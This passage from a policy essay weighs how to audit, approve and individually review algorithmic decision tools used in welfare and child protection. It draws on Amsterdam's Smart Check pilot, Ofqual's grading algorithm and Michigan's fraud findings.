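A fault that affects few families is also hard to detect, even if it does serious harm, such as causing a mother to lose custody because the software confused her with someone else. If a fault harms 12 of the 12,000 families who come to the county's attention in a year, it adds only 0.1 percentage points to the error rate, and a random sample of 600 calls would miss all 12 families more than half the time.

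Independence is also hard to secure, because an auditor usually needs the agency's cooperation. Lighthouse Reports got unusually good access in Amsterdam, but privacy law prevented the city from releasing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back totals. It could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Ofqual was less open, and responded with non-disclosure agreements when the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the grading algorithm, according to EDPS. Laws could give auditors access to records and protect them from dismissal, but someone would still have to pay the auditors and choose what they examine.

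Even a good audit may find faults only after they have harmed people. Testing a model without acting on its results, as Amsterdam did at first, lets an agency find some faults before they hurt anyone. But the later bias appeared only when the city used the adjusted model on live applications. An agency should therefore start with few cases and be ready to reopen every decision that a fault affected. Michigan later reviewed tens of thousands of fraud findings, but by then people had already spent years in debt.

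### Who gets to approve?

In Amsterdam, too, a project went through public review without getting public approval. In late 2021 the developers presented Smart Check to the Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates. The following March the group called for the project to stop because it considered the use of personal data disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The developers removed some variables, including age, and continued. The elected city council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start, and had no vote on whether to go ahead.

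Under Green's proposal, elected members would have voted first, but they might have approved the project anyway, because the city's data-protection officer and Deloitte had both supported it and the early tests looked good. A majority can also approve a system that burdens a minority, and few voters claim welfare. If an agency invites written comments instead, a software company can pay lawyers to write them, while a claimant may never hear about the proposal. Green notes that agencies and companies often ignore public concerns. After 62 civil-society organisations asked the European Commission to ban certain uses of AI in the AI Act, the Commission's proposal allowed most of those uses.

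Delay can also do harm. If the Colorado tool really prevented a fifth of hospital admissions for injury, each year of hearings would leave some children unprotected. That is a reason to match the length of the review to the stakes and the evidence, and to allow a small trial before full approval. The vote should still go ahead, because the people a bad tool would put at risk have no other chance to refuse it.

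### What individual review still does

An analyst can find that a model is accurate and fair on average without determining whether it is right about Sam's family. The grandmother's arrival won't appear in any audit unless a worker writes it down. Someone also has to weigh aims that the outcome data leave out and give the family reasons it can dispute.

Appeals involve the person affected by the decision, who knows the facts of the case best and has the strongest reason to find a mistake. A man whose file contains a stranger's conviction will usually recognise the error at once if somebody shows him the file. But an appeal makes him do the work of challenging the decision, and it can't help people who never learn that they were passed over because of a model. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports that the prospect of a right to appeal raised benefit recipients' trust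 in AI only slightly and did not overcome their basic rejection of it.

Individual discretion also matters after a fault is found but before it is fixed. Once the county's analyst has found the 200 wrong convictions, the developers may need two months to fix the matching software. If the county keeps using the model meanwhile, it can tell workers to check every conviction against a date of birth. Workers then know what to look for and have the records to find it, so they are far more likely to catch the error than when the county only asked them to use their judgment.
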